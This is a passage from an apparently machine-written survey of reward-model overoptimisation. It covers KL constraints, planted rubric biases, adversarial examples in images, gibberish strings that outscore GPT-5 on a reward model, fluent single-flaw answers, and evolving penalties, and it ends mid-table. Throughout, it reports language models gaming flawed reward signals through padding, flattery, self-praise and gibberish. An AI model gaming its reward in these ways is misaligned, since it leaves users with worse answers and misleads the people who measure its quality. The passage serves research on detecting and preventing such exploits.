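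Even in these experiments, the constraint has to measure how similar a text is to the reward model's training data. In a third experiment, on German-to-English translation, that data contained hardly any long, repetitive translations, and the reward model scored them about as highly as normal ones. Translations became more repetitive during training, even under a strong KL penalty. As with the loops described earlier, a language model might not assign such repetitive text a low probability.

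### Planted biases

Real scoring models have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a system has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias at a time. A 27-billion-parameter language model graded answers from 0 to 1 against a rubric (a list of criteria). Answers with a chosen feature then received a bonus of half a point. The feature was particular words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The grade without the bonus was treated as the answer's true quality.

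Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the proxy kept rising while the clean grade fell or stalled. In one medical run, for example, the model began ending its answers by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more.

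All three models that exploited a bias did worse than the untrained model at following instructions, but two of them did slightly better than it on medical questions. On the instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained with the clean grade scored 33.3, and the three that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the cleanly trained one 47.4. The models that exploited the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, while the self-praising model scored 36.1.

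Training did not exploit the tone bias in the instruction-following run or the format bias in the medical run. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in the model's answers for training to discover them, and that longer training might do so, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, staying close to ordinary answers helps prevent training from exploiting features that are rare in ordinary answers to the task.

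The six successful runs suggest a limit on that protection. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with success early in training, using the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 when this odds ratio was near one (0.91 to 1.09), but only after step 450 when it was between 0.53 and 0.57. They propose that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers in which it appears. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the features the model exploited soonest were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so a naturalness filter would probably not reject them.

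### Repeats with newer models

Experiments with recent models still find that gold scores fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied story writing with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. The proxies were smaller language models that picked the better of two stories. In each round, the model being trained wrote two stories for a prompt, and training made the proxy's choice more likely relative to the other story, using a frozen reference model as an anchor.

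One 4-billion-parameter writer reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. The writer was trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict. After training for the task, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges of the same size that answered directly. But writers trained against the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons, including 961 against 803 at this size.

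This supports the main argument for confinement, since accuracy on familiar stories didn't carry over to the stories that optimisation produced. But Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds a similar fall with rubric scores. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. In a science task, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, so part of the fall may be due to poor transfer to new tasks.

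Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their simplified theory, the true values of all possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true value is at most

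σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and about 2pM of these are relevant. Choosing any other reply is a blind guess, so KL beyond about ln(2pM) brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues report that the square-root formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory leaves out generalisation, because it assumes that knowing the value of one reply doesn't help predict the value of any other. A real reward model generalises to new replies, sometimes wrongly. We also can't tell from an upper limit on the gain whether true value will level off or fall once the budget exceeds it.

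Another way to keep the proxy accurate is to retrain it on the optimised model's new outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds of retraining raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Retraining wouldn't reduce the regressional error that they associate with α. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than ones with 70 million.

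### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can train the reward model to give lower scores where it might be wrong, instead of keeping the system close to ordinary text. Xu, Kang and colleagues did this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) with a method called PET. They first trained a normal reward model on human comparisons of summaries. In each later step, best-of-64 sampling selected the summaries that the current reward model scored highest. Training then lowered the scores of these summaries relative to the scores of summaries from a reference model, while a second term kept the reward model's predictions close to the human comparisons. A summary therefore keeps a high score only if lowering it would make those predictions worse.

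They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged how often the trained models' summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

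Removing the penalty ruined the summaries with the ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one. A model can therefore be very far from its reference model by KL and still write summaries about as good as those of a model trained with the usual penalty. However, the best results of each type differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty was unnecessary than that quality improved.

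The mathematical guarantee for PET doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to best-of-n selection and the model at 114 nats was trained with reinforcement learning. The guarantee also assumes that the preference data cover the policy used for comparison and that the reward model can represent the true reward. A single measurement at the end of training can't rule out a later fall in true quality. Because PET keeps the reward model close to the human comparisons, it would preserve systematic mistakes in them, such as a preference for flattery.

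### Errors in the gold model

A gold model also makes errors. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, 0.48. A curve based on gold scores would show a switch from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement. Averaging over many questions removes random errors of this kind but not systematic ones.

In the online discussion, leogao lists three gaps between a score and what people want. The reward model may fail on new text, it may not fit its training data correctly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. A gold-model experiment can measure the first two gaps but not the third. The discussion's opening summary suggests that the third could account for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal for an AI system.

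Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that ranked 79% of held-out story pairs in the same order as Reddit votes. They warn that this doesn't show how well the judge agrees with people about stories written by an optimised model. With those stories, it might mark down good but unusual ones, which would exaggerate the loss of true value, or it might share the proxy's biases, which would hide the loss.

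Wang and colleagues checked their clean grades more directly. Two of them used the same rubrics to regrade answers from 24 points in training, and their grades differed from the automatic ones by 0.095 on average, which is small compared with the planted bonus of 0.5. But this check can't detect anything the rubrics leave out.

Shared bias matters most for errors in natural-sounding text. Suppose the human labellers in the earlier flattery example enjoyed flattery, and a gold model trained on their choices gives flattering replies a score of 3. The proxy then agrees with the gold model on every reply, so its measured error is zero. As the number of drafts increases, the gold score rises towards 3 while the true value falls to zero.

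## Image experiments: adversarial examples and features that predict without being wanted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misjudge it, although people see nothing relevant in the change. Most of the research concerns images. An attacker takes a photograph x that a classifier correctly labels y, and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) as large as possible:

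maximise loss(x + δ, y), where δ is no larger than ε

The usual method takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the limit ε. The resulting picture can still look like a cat even though the classifier confidently labels it a dog.

Optimising text against a reward model is a similar search. The classifier corresponds to the proxy, and what a person would see in the picture corresponds to the true value. Researchers have explained the attack's success in two ways, with opposite implications for confinement. One explanation is that the altered images lie off the data manifold, where the classifier had no training data, so keeping the search on the manifold should prevent most of the errors. The other is that the attack changes faint patterns that do predict the label on ordinary photographs. In that case, the classifier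 relies on those patterns for ordinary images too, and restricting the search to ordinary images doesn't remove that reliance.

### Attacks on and off the manifold

To test the first account, researchers need to know where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a set of images whose manifold they knew by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Every genuine image corresponds to a letter, a font and a few transformation settings, so for any altered image the researchers could search for the closest genuine one.

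Ordinary attacks, which can change each pixel separately, moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it. The genuine image closest to the altered one was nearly always the original. Stutz and colleagues then attacked the transformation settings instead of the pixels, so every image they tried was a genuine picture of the same letter. These attacks also found errors, but successful ones were much harder to find.

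Stutz and colleagues argue that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, which a large enough random test would also find. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. In this experiment, confining attacks to the manifold excluded the errors that extra data didn't reduce, and the remaining errors became less common with more data. The link between test error and attacks on the manifold was weaker for photographs of clothes, where the researchers had to approximate the manifold with a generative model.

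Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a larger experiment with a known manifold. They trained a classifier to detect whether a curve crossed itself, using 66 million drawings, each 60 pixels square and none repeated. A program drew each curve from 1,200 random numbers and worked out the correct answer, so the researchers could move along the manifold by changing those numbers and check after each change whether the correct answer was still the same.

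| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered drawings | 98.75% |
| Most effective attack on the manifold | 94.8% |
| Attack on pixels, hard to see | 12.86% |
| Same attack on pixels, classifier trained with noise | 92.84% |

The attack on pixels raised the error rate by about 86 percentage points and the attack on the manifold by about 4, so Kindermans and Staats report that staying on the manifold made the attack over 90% less effective. The remaining errors were also more forgivable. Among the drawings the classifier got wrong without any attack, 53% were so close to the boundary between the two classes that a tiny change could reverse the right answer, compared with 6% of all drawings. The errors found by the attack on the manifold fell between these two groups in how close they were to the boundary.

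This is the best evidence from images in favour of confinement. Still, the search on the manifold raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%. At double the resolution, the classifier was more accurate, but the attack still more than tripled its error rate, from 0.41% to 1.38%. Even with an exact manifold and correct labels, estimating the error from random drawings would have understated the error a search could find.

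The last row of the table shows a different remedy, in which Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training drawings. This made the classifier accurate over a wider region instead of restricting the search, and it prevented about 92% of the errors from the attack on pixels. The attack still caused far more errors than random noise of the same size. Both kinds of altered drawing were equally likely under the noisy training data, so a likelihood threshold couldn't have separated them.

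Kindermans and Staats don't expect the same success with photographs. They expect that a classifier trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would still be vulnerable. Even their simple task needed a lot of data. With about 33,000 drawings instead of 66 million, accuracy without any attack was only 89.35%. Attackers had also defeated earlier defences that used generative models to keep images on a learned manifold. Kindermans and Staats attribute those failures to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold, not to a flaw in the idea.

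### Rare errors close to almost every point

A classifier can make almost no errors on the manifold even when almost every point on it has an error nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Spheres*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

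The researchers then searched for errors by moving along the sphere from a random starting point. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every point on a sphere is equally probable in this data set, so no test of naturalness could exclude the errors.

High-dimensional geometry explains this. Any line through the centre of the inner sphere meets its surface at two poles, and the points on the surface halfway between them form an equator. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point above or below the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If the network's errors form a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the sphere, the edge of the cap is 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. Nearly all points are close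 to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement keeps the errors further away on average. For n dimensions, the limit is approximately

average distance to nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

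A simpler network in the same study shows how a model can have a very low error rate even when most of its coefficients are wrong. It had 500 coefficients, all of which had to lie within a certain range for it to classify every point correctly. After training on a million points, more than half were outside that range. Their errors cancelled out on a typical point, so the estimated error rate was below one in a billion, but a search could still find points where they did not cancel. The same network reached a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of points.

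The spheres do not show that errors this close are inevitable. The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data. Real images also have a different geometry. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. It misread 0.7% of them, and an error lay an average of 1.3 from a digit. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away on average, so geometry alone did not make such close errors unavoidable.

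Recent work still leaves the cause open. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that real images violate the assumptions of such theorems, but that attacks consistently get easier as image resolution rises. In one comparison, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed was about a fifteenth as large at a resolution of 400 as at 64. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

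### Features that predict the label

The second account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst small change to each image:

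average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but small changes to the pixels can erase or reverse it. One example is a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats. The shape of an animal's ears also predicts the label, but it survives small changes. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use both kinds of feature.

To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that seems to have the wrong labels:

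1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list. In the second version, every cat became a "deer".
3. They changed the photograph slightly, so that the classifier assigned it to the target class while it looked the same to people.
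4. They labelled it with the target class and trained a new classifier on the result.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
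| Altered, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To reach the 43.7% in the last row, the new classifier must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class. A classifier that had learned from visible shapes would have labelled real cats as deer and got almost every photograph wrong, and guessing would have given about 10% on CIFAR-10.

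Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set that, unlike the first, kept mainly the robust features. They first trained a classifier on adversarial examples, which made it robust. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's internal features for it matched those for the training photograph. They gave the adjusted image the training photograph's label. As a control, they built another set the same way using an ordinary classifier's features. They then trained new classifiers on both sets, without adversarial examples.

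| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under a small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Set built from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Control set | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Original set, trained on adversarial examples | 90.83% | 82.48% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained classifier far more robust, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data. Both robust classifiers were less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard one. Non-robust features may therefore contribute real accuracy, and removing them may mean losing some of that accuracy.

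*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, stresses that such features help predict the labels of new natural images and are not just accidents of one training set. On this view, using them counts as a mistake only because people wanted the classifier to use something else.

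### Bugs, features and shortcuts

Some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained classifier gave the intended wrong label 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack of the same size.

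Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the next-class labels. A classifier trained on these altered photographs got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% after the ordinary attack. It assigned 75.9% of them to the next class on the list, so it had learned from the visible shapes. The changes had exploited a quirk of one classifier, unrelated to the classes.

In another of Nakkiran's examples, wrong labels caused the weakness. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker shifted every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A large network that was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped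 after one pass through the data.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs can cause adversarial examples, but they claim that fixing bugs won't be enough to eliminate them, because useful non-robust features also exist. They argue that attacks often work on several classifiers because different classifiers learn the same features from similar data, whereas bugs are specific to one classifier. They add that Nakkiran's result supports this explanation.

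Engstrom and colleagues also answer two objections to the experiment with wrong labels. The first is that small changes could add traces of visible features, which might explain the accuracy after training with random classes. They agree that this can happen, but it can't explain the next-class result, where visible features point to the wrong answer. The second objection is that the new classifier just copies the old one. They reply that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, and that copying the old classifier's features would not help on ordinary photographs unless those features were useful there.

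In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the features are generally useful. They found them far less useful in models that learn without labels, such as models that fill in missing parts of an image or generate new images, than in classifiers trained on labels, and they call them shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Reward models also learn from labels, so they could still depend on such shortcuts. If the same difference holds for text, the probabilities given by a language model trained to predict words may barely depend on a pattern that strongly affects a reward model's scores, and a filter based on those probabilities could miss changes to that pattern.

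The two accounts are compatible. Nakkiran suggests that an ordinary attack moves an image partly along the manifold, towards real features of the target class, and partly off it in meaningless directions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks that use non-robust features from those that exploit bugs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that neither account is complete. It finds that the set of all images a classifier confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions in robust classifiers. Similarly, a reward model may give high scores to a much wider variety of texts than people would.

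### Length as a non-robust feature

In text, length can be a non-robust feature. Suppose a reward model scores long replies higher, and half the reference model's replies are long. If 80% of the long replies are good, compared with 30% of the short ones, then length predicts quality, and sending only long replies raises the share of good replies from 55% to 80%.

Suppose training instead teaches the model to pad its short replies. Every reply is then long, but the padding adds no information, so the share of good replies stays at 55%.

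| System | Long, good | Long, poor | Short, good | Short, poor | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 15% | 35% | 0 |
| Sends only long replies | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Pads every short reply | 55% | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.85 nats |

Both optimised systems get the same score for length, so anyone who relied on the old link between length and quality would expect 80% of either system's replies to be good. If the padding also spoiled a third of the good short replies, only 50% of replies would be good, less than before optimisation.

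Most versions of confinement would allow the padding. The last column is based on the assumption that the padded replies read like the long ones the reference model already writes. If so, a KL budget of 0.9 nats allows both systems, although only one of them raises quality.

Padding a reply is the causal error described earlier, which affects training but not best-of-n. Like adding a cat's texture to a photograph of a dog, it changes a feature without changing what that feature used to indicate. To preserve the link between length and quality, a filter would have to reject long replies that contain too little information. Fluency and probability are poor tests of how much information a reply contains, and a filter that could measure this reliably would already be measuring part of the true value.

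Even if the link is preserved on average, it can fail for individual texts. Without any optimisation, a short reply can be excellent and a long one worthless. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can likewise mislead an image classifier on unaltered photographs. If they can, a search through ordinary photographs could find errors, as best-of-n does when it picks a flattering reply that the reference model wrote.

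Nakkiran's experiment also suggests a way to tell some errors apart. If a high score comes from a bug in one reward model, a separately trained reward model should usually give the same text a lower score. Like averaging several reward models, this comparison doesn't help with a misleading feature that all the models have learned.

### How far the results carry over to text

Pixels can change by amounts too small to see, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. The closest equivalent of an invisible change is one that doesn't affect the quality people judge, such as adding a line break or swapping in a synonym. Such a change can still affect a reward model's score. But the distances in the sphere theorem and in the attacks on photographs have no direct counterpart in text, so those figures don't apply to text.

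Text optimisation also has more freedom, because a language model can write an entirely different reply, whereas an image attack usually has to stay within a small distance of one photograph. In the experiment with curves, larger moves along the manifold didn't help the attacker beyond a certain point, because they often changed the correct answer or made the drawing easier to classify. Whether the same is true of text depends on the reward model. If the reward model is biased towards length, for example, moving further from the original reply could keep raising the score.

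Reward models are also far less accurate than these image classifiers. The sphere network's errors were too rare to find by random testing, so their closeness to ordinary points needed an explanation. A reward model that picks the wrong reply in a quarter of familiar comparisons makes many ordinary errors, which a search can find without any unusual geometry.

The biggest difference is that a program labelled the curves correctly, so more data brought the classifier closer to the true answer, whereas more human comparisons can reinforce a bias that the labellers share. Stutz and colleagues' finding that errors on the manifold shrink with more data therefore applies only to errors that the labels can correct. The curve classifier also learned from 66 million labels, more than 200 times the 300,000 comparisons in the largest of the text experiments described earlier.

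## Experiments that close off one kind of exploit and look for the next

Suppose a reward model overrates both padding and flattery. If a developer bans padding, training may produce flattery instead, and users may be no better off. Some people conclude that rules about text only replace one exploit with another. Researchers have tested this by blocking gibberish, long answers and various bad habits, and checking what optimisation produced instead.

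### What pure relocation would look like

We can test the claim with two training runs that start from the same model, one with the constraint and one without, and compare them once both have raised the proxy by the same amount. If the constraint only shifts the model to another exploit, the proxy will overestimate true value by at least as much in the constrained run as in the unconstrained one. Since the proxy is true value plus error, true value will be no higher in the constrained run.

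Suppose the unconstrained run gains 3 points on the flawed measure, 1 from real improvement and 2 from padding. With padding banned, another run also gains 3 points. If 2 of those points come from flattery, the ban has only replaced one error with another of the same size. If 1 point comes from flattery and 2 from real improvement, the ban has reduced the error, even though the model has found a new exploit.

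Comparing the runs after the same number of training steps would be misleading, because a constraint can also slow training. A run that has gained less has usually exploited less, and stopping the unconstrained run early might have worked just as well as the constraint. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the penalised run reached each proxy score at a smaller divergence. Before the gold score peaked, the penalised run therefore had a lower gold score and a larger overestimate than the unpenalised run at the same proxy score, so the penalty did worse than pure relocation.

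### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get higher scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They did not limit the search to natural text, so there was no KL penalty and no requirement that the text mean anything. They then scored eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts.

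| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish, stronger version of the attack | +43.78 |
| Optimised gibberish, weaker version | +33.64 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |

All 800 outputs from the stronger version scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Its response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog was a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages. The average lead was 26.3 points, and the usual formula for converting score differences into preferences predicts from this that people would choose the gibberish with odds of about 260 billion to one.

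High-scoring strings are rare even among gibberish, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain their scores. Random tokens did badly, and before training, the attacking model's outputs averaged −18.15, with only about 1% of them beating GPT-5. It took a search to find strings that scored highly. Their scores can also depend on length. In the weaker version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a test on shorter strings would have missed the problem.

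A rule that admits only readable text would exclude all of this, and an ordinary KL penalty probably would too. Under the ideal KL-penalised formula with β = 0.1, a lead of 26.3 points offsets 263 nats of improbability, or 0.13 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. That is less than the 0.4 nats per token measured earlier for repetitive loops in GPT-2's output. With β = 0.001, however, the same lead offsets almost 13 nats per token, which could be enough to allow nearly random tokens.

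Scores from different reward models can't be compared directly, so the attacks in different studies can't be ranked by how many points they gained. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a related reward model built on Qwen3-8B, where the gibberish averaged 16.86 in one version and 14.81 in the other, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers. A score of 16.86 is far above the score of a good answer on this reward model, but slightly below the score of a good answer on the first.

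Optimising against the first reward model can also make a model worse when no one is trying to produce gibberish. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.5% to 11.3%, and the chat score fell from 69.0 to 60.0 out of 100, while the average length of the replies barely changed. The reward model may not explain the whole drop in maths accuracy, because accuracy on the same problems also fell, to 42.4%, in a run that rewarded maths answers only for being correct.

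### Fluent answers with a single flaw

A search limited to readable text can still find plenty of flaws in a measure to exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of general instructions.

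The flaws fall into five categories: appealing to false or irrelevant authority; faulty reasoning; leaning too far towards what the user wants or omitting proper caveats; answering a different question; and hiding an error with polished style. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each reward model failed to score the sound answer higher. Random guessing would fail on 50% of pairs.

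| Reward model (parameters) | All | Authority | Reasoning | Pleasing the user | Off topic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 32 | 43 | 26 | 17 | 48 | 24 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 30 | 10 | 34 | 37 | 48 | 21 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 26 | 45 | 16 | 35 | 11 | 20 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 17 | 22 | 11 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 29 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 53 | 28 |
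| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 16 | 28 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 28 | 19 | 21 | 26 | 46 | 24 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 20 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 12 |

The largest reward model made more errors than two smaller ones, so size alone doesn't prevent them. The models also had different weaknesses. GRM-Llama-3.2 often made errors when the flawed answer used false authority but rarely when it answered the wrong question, while the reverse was true of RM-Mistral. Some individual flaws caused more errors than the results by category suggest. When the flawed answer just dropped words such as "likely" and "generally", GRM-Llama-3.2 failed to score the more careful answer higher in 79% of pairs.

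These rates show that exploitable flaws exist in fluent text of normal length. We can't infer from the rates how often a search would find such flaws, because people and language models wrote the flawed answers and no optimiser selected them.

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. For each one, they picked the three or four professional-domain flaws that most often caused errors, estimated how those flaws changed the model's internal representation of an answer, and made its final score less sensitive to that change. The error rate on those flaws fell by more than 20 percentage points on average. The error rate on the remaining flaws rose slightly for three models and fell for five, with an average drop of about one percentage point. Fixing some errors therefore did not create others among the flaws tested, but the experiment did not test for relocation, which happens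 when a search looks for new flaws. The test pairs were the same before and after the repair, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a language model on the repaired reward models to see what flaws it would find.

### Searching for bad answers in ordinary language

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for exploits by training a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored higher than usual and a second reward model scored low. Against three leading reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters, more than 80% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the target gave the higher score to the worse of two answers.

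A separate experiment used a gold reward model to apply a stricter standard. An attack counted only if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The search found such an attack for every test prompt. A model trained against the same target in the usual way met the standard for only 1.3% of test prompts, even after training for three times as long as it took to get the best results. A reward model can therefore have many flaws that ordinary training hasn't found yet, and a rule that blocks the first exploit may lead training to some of them.

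Some of the attacks would not pass as natural text, because the answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. A good naturalness filter might catch these, so the success rates overstate what a search confined to natural text could do.

In the next stage of the experiment, the researchers added about 1,000 of the attacks to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model. They then attacked that one and repeated the process. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded, and language models could train on the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This counts against the idea that the repairs only moved the flaws to other places the search could reach, because the search should then have kept finding them.

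However, the search only finds flaws on which two reward models disagree. If both overrate flattery, the search will miss that flaw. Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts quality. Among the attacking model's outputs, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer. Among ordinary replies it was −0.05, or almost no relation. Disagreement is therefore good for finding strange answers but of little use for identifying which ordinary answers have inflated scores.

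The attacks that used gibberish and those that used readable text had different reward models and measures of success, so comparing them can't show whether banning gibberish leaves a smaller overestimate of true value for the same gain in proxy score. Testing that would require two searches against the same reward model, one with the ban and one without, and the same measure of true value for both.

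### Penalties that follow the exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, come closest to the comparison that relocation calls for. Their method, Dynalize, begins with an ordinary reward model and an empty list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring ones and can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the training reward becomes

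reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed flaws in y)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. A penalty drops off the list once the sampled replies no longer show the flaw.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks for 200 steps, with and without the penalties. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists, and the outside measure of quality was MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling sessions scored from 1 to 6. In the writing task, the model wrote short stories. The reward model was trained on people's choices between stories, and the outside measure was a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. A language model marked both benchmarks.

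| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
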